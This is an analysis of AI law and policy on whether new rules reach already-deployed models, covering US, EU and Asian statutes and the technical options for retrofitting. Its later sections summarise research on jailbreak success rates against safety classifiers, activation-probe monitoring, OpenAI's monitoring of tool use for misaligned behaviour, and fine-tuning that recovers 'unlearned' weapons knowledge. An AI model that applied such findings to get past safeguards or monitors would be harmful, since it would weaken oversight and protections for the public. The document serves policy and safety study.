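The EU's AI Act is much clearer than the American law about whether it applies to products already on the market. Falvey and Gardephe had to work out from labels, headings and missing words which American limits covered existing stock. Article 111 of the AI Act addresses the question directly, although it leaves room for argument about units and significant changes.

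The labels fit the new prohibitions less well. The rule bans apps designed to digitally undress people without their consent. For a general image generator, it works more like a safety standard, because the provider can keep the system on the market by adding adequate safeguards. Unlike the high-risk requirements, this standard covers existing systems. Lawmakers evidently thought the harm too serious to leave older systems out, and putting the rule among the prohibitions let them cover those systems without amending the exemption.

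The distinction between requirements and prohibitions does not explain the duties on general-purpose models and AI-generated content either. These duties are requirements, yet they cover older models and systems after a grace period. The CPSC similarly gave child care centres two years to replace their cribs.

One possible explanation is that some requirements are easier to meet after release. A provider can write a copyright policy for an old model or add a watermark to its pictures, but it can't easily change the data a hiring system was trained on. The deadline for public authorities weakens this explanation. A city council and a private employer may use the same hiring software, and the provider must bring the council's version up to the high-risk requirements by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers therefore thought existing high-risk systems could comply, at least with several years' notice.

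There is a case for protecting people from public authorities first, since nobody can choose a different police force or immigration office. The case is less convincing for hiring, because job applicants have no more say over a private employer's software than over a local council's.

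## Do American and Asian AI laws reach models already deployed?

Most of these laws cover deployed models only for some purposes. California and New York require large developers to follow a safety framework for all their most powerful models, old or new, but require a public report on a particular model only when the developer releases or substantially modifies it. Colorado's law applies to decisions and California's chatbot law applies to conversations, so both cover software already running when they took effect. Vietnam sets a deadline for existing systems to comply.

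As of December 2026, Congress has not passed any of the three main federal proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but it is less clear how their routine requirements would apply to models already released.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That is ten times the level at which EU law presumes a model needs the EU's strictest safeguards.

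According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", and review it at least once a year. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework duty, one of the law's main ones, has no cut-off for older models, so a model released in August 2025 came under its developer's framework on January 1, 2026.

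Parts of the framework come too late for such a model. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it decided to deploy this one in 2025. The framework's procedures for responding to safety incidents are still useful. All frontier developers, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and the law does not exempt incidents involving older models.

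A developer's other main duty is to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys each new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

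Under SB 53, the developer of the August 2025 model can keep offering it without a report, even to new customers. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes such as use, modification or copying. On its own, that definition could cover continued supply, much as "offer for sale" covered toys already on the shelf in the phthalates case. But the law distinguishes new models from existing ones and requires a report on an existing model only after a substantial modification.

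This wording is clearer than the CPSIA's, although SB 53 does not define "new". A developer might argue that a model it finished training in 2025 but released in February 2026 was no longer new. That argument would probably fail, because deployment triggers the duty and the model had not been deployed before. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the report by arranging a trial in December 2025.

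SB 53 also leaves "substantially modified" undefined, but it requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. The company chooses this test, though the public can read it and the state can penalise a developer that does not follow it. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish a framework, so the public may not know which changes it considers big enough.

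An older model can also become a frontier model, because the law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) as well as for the original training. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model in 2025 and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve it in 2026. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the improved version is a frontier model and needs a report at release, even though the original did not.

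California cannot use SB 53 to order a dangerous model off the market. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely, which was in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but a developer that has published its report and followed its framework may keep supplying a risky model without breaking this law.

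### A California law that looks back to 2022

California had already passed an AI law that covers older systems. AB 2013, enacted in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the earlier law covers systems and substantial modifications "released on or after January 1, 2022", with documentation due by 1 January 2026.

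The developer of a chatbot released in 2023 and still available in 2026 therefore had to document training it had finished before the legislature passed AB 2013. A chatbot released in 2021 was exempt unless the developer had substantially modified it since. The law counts an update as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning.

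Some developers may no longer have full records from 2022. AB 2013 reduces that problem by requiring only a high-level summary of the data, but unlike the European guidelines, it has no procedure for explaining that records are missing.

The contrast between the two California laws is good evidence that SB 53's reports were meant for later releases. Courts often assume that a legislature chooses different words on purpose, as Gardephe did when he compared two sections of the CPSIA. The inference is stronger than usual here because it rests on the word "new" in SB 53, not only on an omission.

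### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

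The bill the legislature first passed would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act focuses on disclosure instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Later violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

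New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The word "operating" plainly includes a model released in 2025 that still answers New Yorkers' questions in January 2027, so a developer can't escape the act by saying that it trained and released all its models before the act took effect.

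But a model can fall within the act's scope without triggering every duty. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Frontier developers must report safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. These duties apply from the start, but the transparency report, as in California, is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

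The gap for older models will be small in practice. A frontier model released in June 2026 will not be new when the New York law takes effect, but California law will already have required a public report on it if the developer offered it there. The models without a report under either law will mainly be those released before 2026 and not substantially modified since. Providers will have retired many of the hosted ones by the time the New York law takes effect.

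New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so it may be able to say how large a change counts as substantial. Firms facing the lead limits had only the general counsel's opinion to guide them.

### Decisions and conversations

Colorado's AI law applies regardless of when a model was released. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay the law.

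Suppose an employer covered by the law bought a hiring tool in 2024 and has not changed it since. If the tool leads the employer to reject an applicant on 30 December 2026, the law does not apply. An applicant rejected in the same way on 4 January 2027 is entitled to the disclosures the law requires, can correct inaccurate personal information, and in some cases can have a person reconsider the decision. In the EU, the same unchanged tool could stay exempt indefinitely.

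Colorado's approach resembles the crib rule, which covered hotels as well as shops. The Colorado law is unlikely to count as retroactive, because it does not apply to earlier decisions. An employer may still have trouble with an old tool if the supplier never wrote the documentation that the employer now needs.

The law also exempts many industries likely to use such tools, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a commentary by a privacy group. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

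California took a similar approach to companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Its law SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, 80 days after the governor signed it. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours during a long conversation to take a break.

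These duties apply to whoever makes the chatbot available to someone in California. The law did not exempt older products such as Replika, a companion app launched in 2017. Each conversation in 2026 had to meet the new requirements, even if the user had been talking to the same chatbot for years. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

SB 243 regulates the service rather than the model. An operator can add a warning or a crisis line referral without retraining the model, and its duties stay the same if it switches to another model. The law therefore does not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one. It also does not cover someone who runs an open-weight model at home for their own use, because that person is not offering a chatbot to anyone else.

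### Three federal proposals

The three federal proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's duties could continue.

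Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the **FRONTIER Act** on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

The July bill copied the state laws' trigger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer would have to publish a report "before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model". A model deployed before the law took effect would therefore not need a report until its developer substantially modified it. Large developers would also have to report any catastrophic risk arising from their models, a duty that can apply to a model of any age.

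The bill's emergency power goes further. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the Commerce Secretary could order developers to suspend or restrict their models, including those they use only internally. This power must cover deployed models, because a developer can suspend only a model it is already running or supplying. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* says the power applies to models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

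The government would need to learn of such a danger before it could act. Another LessWrong essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of the four kinds of incident reportable under the July bill need not involve harm to anyone. A developer might therefore have to report a dangerous fault in a deployed model before it injured anyone. Hashim and colleagues write that Trahan's revised bill still includes a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill would therefore create no general standard that older models had to meet.

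The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the CPSIA, it raises the question of whether a new rule covers products already on the market. Suppose a developer releases a model in March and the approval requirement begins in September. If "release" means only first making the model available to the public, the developer needs no approval. If it also means continuing to offer the model, the developer must get approval by September or withdraw it.

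The usual meaning of "release" favours the developer, since people normally speak of a company releasing a model once, on a certain date. Congress could avoid the argument by stating whether a provider needs approval to keep supplying an existing model. If Congress wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models after release, the act's blocking power would also need to cover continued supply.

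**The SAFE AI Act** is the strictest of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them to the public or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

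The draft would give the Secretary a separate emergency power, which Jacobs describes as the power "to stop dangerous models when they pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That description fits a model already in use at least as well as an unreleased one. The Secretary would get this power almost immediately, while most other measures would begin after 18 months.

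This delay makes the treatment of existing models more important. Suppose Congress enacted the draft in January 2027 and the tests began in July 2028. By then, providers would have retired many of the hosted models available at enactment, but developers would have released others. A duty to test before deployment does not by itself require developers to test those models afterward, and it gives them a reason to release a model that might fail in June rather than August.

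The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It is fair to apply such a rule to a provider that keeps a hosted model running after the rule takes effect, because the provider can still switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model released in 2026 could argue that liability for what a downloaded copy does in 2029 is a new burden on a past release. Under *Landgraf*, a court that agreed would require clear wording from Congress before applying the rule.

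The emergency powers have a similar limit, because an order to a developer does not reach downloaded copies. The government can already act on hosted models without any of these bills, as it did with its order on Fable 5. A dedicated power would let it act on grounds of safety instead of the user's nationality. The SAFE draft's sponsors also promise due process.

### Vietnam and South Korea

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, has a transition clause for systems already in operation on that date. They must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 if they are in healthcare, education or finance. A hospital that began using a diagnostic system in 2025 can therefore keep using it while the hospital and the provider prepare, but a system that enters operation in April 2026 gets no extra time.

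The hospital could still lose the system during the transition, because the authorities can have it suspended or shut down if they decide that it risks causing serious harm. Vietnam put the ordinary deadline and this emergency power in the same clause.

The longer deadline covers some of the fields where a faulty system could do the most damage. Hospitals and banks probably got more time because they may find it hardest to replace a system quickly. The extra time eventually runs out, unlike the EU's exemption for high-risk systems in private use.

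South Korea relies on delayed enforcement instead. Its AI Basic Act became law in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, which gave firms a year to prepare. The science ministry then said it would not impose fines for at least another year. The delay applies equally to systems launched before and after the law took effect.

The duties depend largely on what a firm provides. For example, a company that provides generative AI must label its output, and the developer of a very large system must manage risks throughout the system's life. The second duty would make little sense if it ended at release. As with the CPSC's suspension of testing in 2009, firms still have a legal duty while the agency is not penalising breaches.

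### The triggers compared

Several of these rules can apply to the same model, so the table groups duties rather than whole laws. For example, a frontier model released in 2025 may need no transparency report in California, but its developer must report serious incidents involving it, and a company that uses it in a companion chatbot must follow SB 243.

| What triggers the duty | Examples | Effect on a model released earlier |
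|---|---|---|
| Being a frontier developer | Safety frameworks and incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered from the start |
| Releasing a new model or substantially modifying an old one | Transparency reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER bill | No report until a substantial modification |
| First release or deployment | Approval under the MONITOR Act; routine tests under the SAFE draft | Probably not covered without further wording |
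| Continued service or use | SB 243; Colorado's law; South Korea's labelling duty | Covered when someone provides or uses it |
| A deadline for existing systems | AB 2013, for systems released since 2022; Vietnam's law | Covered by the deadline |
| Serious and immediate danger | Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER bill and the SAFE draft | Covered at any age, if the bill becomes law |

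## Can a deployed model be brought up to a new standard?

A deployed model can usually meet a requirement for documents, tests or filters, especially if its provider hosts it. Further training can suppress dangerous knowledge, but it often damages harmless knowledge too, and users may be able to recover what the developer tried to remove. If a law restricts training data, the developer of an existing model can comply only by training a new one.

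A shop in 2009 could not remove the lead from a toy car's axles. An AI developer is more likely to be able to retrofit an existing model, meaning bring it up to a new requirement without replacing it, but how likely depends on what the law demands.

| Requirement | What the developer needs | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish documents | Records of how it made the model | Possible if the records survive | Possible if the records survive |
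| Run new tests | The exact version, computing power and skilled testers | Possible | Possible, and outsiders can do it too |
| Add filters or monitoring | Control of the computers that run the model | Possible | Only where a company runs it for others |
| Change the model by further training | The weights and suitable examples | Possible, with uncertain results | Affects new downloads only, and users may undo it |
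| Retrain from the start | Training data and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars | Produces a new model | Produces a new model, while old copies remain |

### Documents

A developer can write a safety framework or a plan for handling incidents at any time. These documents describe what the company will do from now on, so the model's age hardly matters. But the developer may no longer have the information needed to summarize an older model's training data. The EU guidelines therefore let providers of older models explain such gaps instead of retraining.

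Publishing a document doesn't change the model, so the work is much the same for hosted and open-weight models. The hard case is an open-weight model whose developer has closed down. People may still be running it, but they can't describe training they didn't carry out.

### Testing a toy and testing a model

A laboratory can report the lead in a toy's axle as one number and compare it with a limit of 600 ppm. Testing was expensive in 2009 because a shop might stock more than 25,000 different products. One test of an AI model covers every exact copy, but deciding what to measure is much harder.

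The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a research project that compares AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It spent about $40,000, or $4,400 per model, on 21,730 test runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times to check reliability would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. For a shop with 25,000 products, $36,000 would be less than $1.50 per product for testing.

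Those prices are for standard benchmarks, and a serious safety evaluation also needs skilled people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to get past one set of filters, which is most of a working year for one person. Writing new tests is also expensive. The data and questions for WMDP, a widely used test of knowledge related to weapons, cost more than $200,000 (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). A frontier developer can easily afford such sums, but a small company that has fine-tuned an old model may not be able to.

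The result also depends on how testers run the model. Hugging Face cites an agent that completed 60 per cent of its tasks in a single run, but only 25 per cent when it had to succeed in all eight runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that a single score does not show how much computing power testers allowed. Testers often raise the limit until the score stops improving, but the evaluation group METR (2026) points out that some scores may never level off.

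Suppose a law bars models that can complete a certain hacking task. A model might fail the task when testers spend $10 on each attempt but complete it when they spend $1,000. The same model would then be legal under one test and illegal under the other. A toy's lead content, by contrast, stays the same however long the laboratory spends testing it.

Some tests are also easier to pass than they look. Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so guessing at random should give a score of 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues scored 46 per cent on the biology questions by choosing the longest answer. On the original version of an airline customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks.

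Congress avoided some arguments of this kind by limiting the lead in each part of a product instead of the amount a child would absorb from it. A legislature could similarly specify the details of an AI test, including the model version, the tools the model may use, the spending limit and the number of runs. Developers would then know what they had to do, but they could also train their models for that test, which would make a pass less informative.

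Hosted and open-weight models need different tests. Testers can examine a hosted model together with its filters, because that is the service customers get. They have to test an open-weight model without filters and after further training, since anyone who downloads it can change it. A regulator can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but it depends on a hosted model's provider for access and for assurance that the version hasn't changed.

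### Filters around a hosted model

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on filters. It uses classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers and block those that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. A provider can therefore build such a filter for an old model without records of how that model was trained.

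Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The test used 10,000 artificial attempts, according to *Exstill* (2026), a technical paper on how AI companies screen their traffic. The classifiers needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. This was still an improvement on a prototype that, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had high rates of wrongful refusal.

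Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation the system needs by checking traffic in two stages. First, a simple probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing an answer. The probe adds very little computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

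They ran this system in the background on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The model had been in service since the autumn, so this tested a real retrofit. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage. The table compares the system with three earlier designs.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
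|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The amount of extra computing power required has fallen impressively. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1 per cent to what Claude Opus 4 needs. The final system is probably more secure too. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, and at the first system's rate they would have found three or four. But one discovery is too few to tell how much security has improved.

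Anthropic also says the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from the original 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent, or only about one request in 2,000. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design refused 0.073 per cent of live requests, so by that measure the fall was closer to a third.

That average is a poor guide to how often a biologist's harmless requests would be refused. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological designs, tested three Claude models on harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.8 6.6 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, but it didn't refuse any of the toxins either. Some of these refusals may have come from the models' own training, so they do not measure the effect of filters alone. Still, a rule that seems to burden users very little on average could seriously disrupt a laboratory's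 work.

Other kinds of monitoring cost more. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its developers did not intend, whenever customers' Astra models use tools. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI calls the computing cost significant.

A filter also has to detect the problem in the text it checks. It can block instructions for making a weapon, but it may not detect that a hiring tool ranks women slightly lower than men, because each ranking may look reasonable on its own. To comply with a law against such bias, the provider would have to test many decisions together and perhaps change the model.

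The developer of an open-weight model could publish a filter alongside the weights, and a law could require companies to use it when they run the model for others, but someone who runs the model at home can leave it out. Each model would need its own probe, because a probe is trained on one model's activations.

### Removing knowledge by further training

Filters leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead train the model further to refuse certain requests, or try to remove the knowledge itself, which researchers call unlearning. One unlearning method trains the model to become worse at predicting hazardous text. Another, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text while changing its response to other text as little as possible.

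Unlearning is attractive for old models because the developer needs the weights and examples of both kinds of text, but not the original training data. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a study of how to test unlearning, points out that hazardous knowledge often enters a model in ways its developer cannot fully control, so the available remedy is to remove it afterwards. But it treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution".

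*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested five methods for removing knowledge from the open-weight model Llama-3-8B. The model answered 69 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly before treatment and between 25 and 33 per cent afterwards, which is close to guessing. But when the researchers tried to draw the knowledge out, the scores ranged from 28 to 62 per cent, which shows that some methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

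RMU resisted best, at 28 per cent, but it did the most damage to related knowledge. The researchers also asked 100 harmless questions about neighbouring areas of biology. The original model answered all of them correctly, the RMU version answered 26, and the versions treated with other methods answered between 29 and 48. An AI model wrote these questions and no biologist checked them, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the losses are too large to ignore. A clinic that relied on the treated model might find it much worse at ordinary microbiology than before.

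RMU did less harm to a second model, Zephyr-7B, which answered 98 of the harmless questions before the treatment and 47 after it. A regulator therefore couldn't approve a method once and assume it would work equally well on every model.

A low test score is also weak evidence of what has changed inside the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how 12 unlearning methods affected the parameters of four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the methods changed the model so little that the researchers classed them as having no real effect. RMU changed the parameters' sensitivity to hazardous text by 7.1 per cent, but also changed their sensitivity to harmless text on related subjects by 6.0 per cent.

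A more promising method confines hazardous knowledge to one part of the model and then removes that part. Many recent models have layers containing blocks called experts, and use only a few of these experts for each piece of text. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, added eight new experts to each such layer in existing open-weight models. They trained the models to keep hazardous knowledge in the new experts, removed those experts, and used a light version of RMU to clean up what remained of the knowledge.

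On the model Qwen3.5, this reduced the WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 82.4 to 77.2. The researchers then compared how well the effects of different methods lasted through ordinary further training on 250 million tokens (words or parts of words). With their method, the biology score rose to 42.8 per cent. With RMU alone, the best of the older methods on this model, it rose from 44.1 to 78.3.

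For models that people download, the comparison is less favourable than it looks. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for the further training and cut them out again at the end, so any hazardous knowledge those experts picked up was removed with them. Someone who downloads the finished model does not have those experts, and the experiment did not test further training without them. The method also worked less well on another model, Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 per cent.

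Removing some of a model's experts (its specialised subnetworks) could still help a developer that wants to update an old model and release it again. The developer could also keep the full version for approved researchers. Adding the experts back to Qwen3.5 restored its score to 80.8 per cent.

Unlearning is least dependable for open-weight models, where a law would need it most. Users of a hosted model normally can't change its weights, and the provider can add a filter, which does less damage to harmless knowledge than unlearning does. Users of an open-weight model can remove a filter, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. But they can also train the model further, and even training on harmless data may bring back the knowledge that unlearning removed.

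### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid this problem by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but only before it trains the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. In one version of the filter, they removed every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In another, they ran some of those documents through a classifier and restored the ones it labelled harmless.

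The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models trained on filtered data still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models with safeguards added after the initial training.

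A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and filtering did not appear to prevent general bad behaviour such as abusive language. The models were much weaker than leading ones, and the researchers tested them on harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering can also remove useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how developers must choose between leaving in some dangerous text and removing text that makes the model more capable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced the loss of useful text by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth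 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, every 50 training steps, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the text they had removed. This model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much further training to catch up on medical text as one made with filtering alone. Applying RMU after training increased the amount of further training needed by only about half.

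But the filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment caught up after about 100,000 tokens, so a 20-fold improvement still came to only 2.1 million. O'Brien and colleagues had reported resistance to 300 million. The two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical articles, which it may get better at partly by learning the articles' style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked specialised questions. A law that required models to resist "further training" would have to specify which measure applied.

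None of these methods can retrofit a deployed model. The developer would have to filter the data and train again. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of today's most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Few companies would spend that on a hosted model they planned to retire within a year or two. Most would move customers to a newer model instead. A requirement that only retraining can meet therefore works like a ban on the old model, even if it is written as a standard.

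Developers can prepare for some later requirements. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with separate modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Switching off a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject, and the ability was harder to restore than if it had been removed by unlearning. The method worked at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though leading models are much larger. One training run could also replace five separate runs on differently filtered data.

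A provider with such a model could respond to a new law on virology by switching off one module for most customers. But it has to choose the modules before training, and *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that new restrictions may emerge afterwards. A virology module built in 2026 would not help a provider comply with a 2028 law on a danger nobody had foreseen.

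## Should new safety requirements reach deployed models?

New safety requirements should usually apply to deployed models that someone is still supplying, once the supplier has had time to comply. The case for applying them is weaker if the developer could comply only by training a new model, or if the old one is about to be retired anyway.

Supporters of covering deployed models argue that a model's danger depends on what it can do and how well its provider guards it, not on when it came out. Exempting deployed models would, they say, keep dangerous ones in use and reward developers for releasing models just before the deadline. They also argue that notice and time to comply remove most of the unfairness of changing the rules for a product already on the market. All of these claims face serious objections.

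### Does a model's age affect its danger?

Suppose a law against AI models helping people make nerve agents takes effect in August, and two models, one released in June and the other in September, give a novice the same help. His victims are in the same danger whichever model he used, so a legislature needs a reason other than safety to exempt the June model.

Newer models are usually more capable, so a legislature worried about abilities that only the latest models have could exempt older ones and lose little. That is a good reason not to test every model ever released, but a computing-power threshold like California's would exempt most weak models, whatever their age. An old model can also become more dangerous without changing, because a model that fails at hacking with a 2026 computing budget may succeed with a larger budget in 2028.

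An old model also has a record of use. If it often garbled patients' letters, clinics would probably have noticed by now. But the record is poor evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 0.5 per cent chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster would have a 99 per cent chance of going two years without doing so. People who want to misuse the model have also had two years to find its weak points.

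Legislatures have often been more lenient with old products than with new ones. The engineer and lawyer Peter Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, found this pattern across American safety law. For familiar hazards, such as chemicals in workplaces, an agency had to show a significant risk before it could impose a standard. For new drugs and food additives, the manufacturer had to prove that its product was safe, and the agency could refuse permission simply because it did not know whether it was. Huber thought the reason was mainly political, since people complain when they lose a product they use but don't miss one that was never sold.

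Huber argued that this leniency could make people less safe, because most new products replace old ones. The US Food and Drug Administration banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, but the law did not let the agency consider the glass bottles people would use instead. Exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones arrived. Huber wanted agencies to compare each product with its likely substitute.

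For AI, it is also useful to compare the deployed model with whatever replaces it. The public is probably safer if a rule moves a clinic from an unfiltered 2026 model to a filtered 2028 one, but may be less safe if the rule moves a hobbyist from a hosted model with filters to a downloaded model without any.

Huber also thought that new technologies were "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". Marchant, in *Lessons for New Technologies*, later extended Huber's criticism to the regulation of emerging technologies. Huber's optimism is harder to defend for AI, because a more capable model can do more harm as well as more good. His work therefore supports checking old models more strongly than it supports relaxing the rules on new ones.

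### What does an exemption encourage?

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 exempted existing power plants from the stricter limits it set for new ones, a practice known as grandfathering. Nearly four decades later, many of those plants were still running and produced most of the air pollution from power plants (Shavell, *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, 2008). *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) explained that the exemption gave old plants an advantage over new ones. Their owners therefore had a reason to keep them open longer than they would have without any regulation.

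*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) studied coal boilers under the act's sulphur dioxide rules and found that exempt boilers ran more, lasted longer and had higher emission rates. According to the legal scholar Bruce Huber (2011), protecting old equipment can, in extreme cases, leave more pollution than keeping the old policy would have.

A provider could respond in the same way if a new model needed burdensome safeguards and its old one did not. This becomes more likely as the burden grows. Few providers would keep an outdated model in service to avoid the small amount of extra computing that Anthropic's latest filters need, but some might do so to avoid months of testing.

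The comparison with coal probably exaggerates the danger for hosted models, because customers leave an old AI model when a better one appears, while electricity from an old plant is as useful as electricity from a new one. The comparison may understate the danger for open-weight models, which cost their developers almost nothing to keep online and never wear out.

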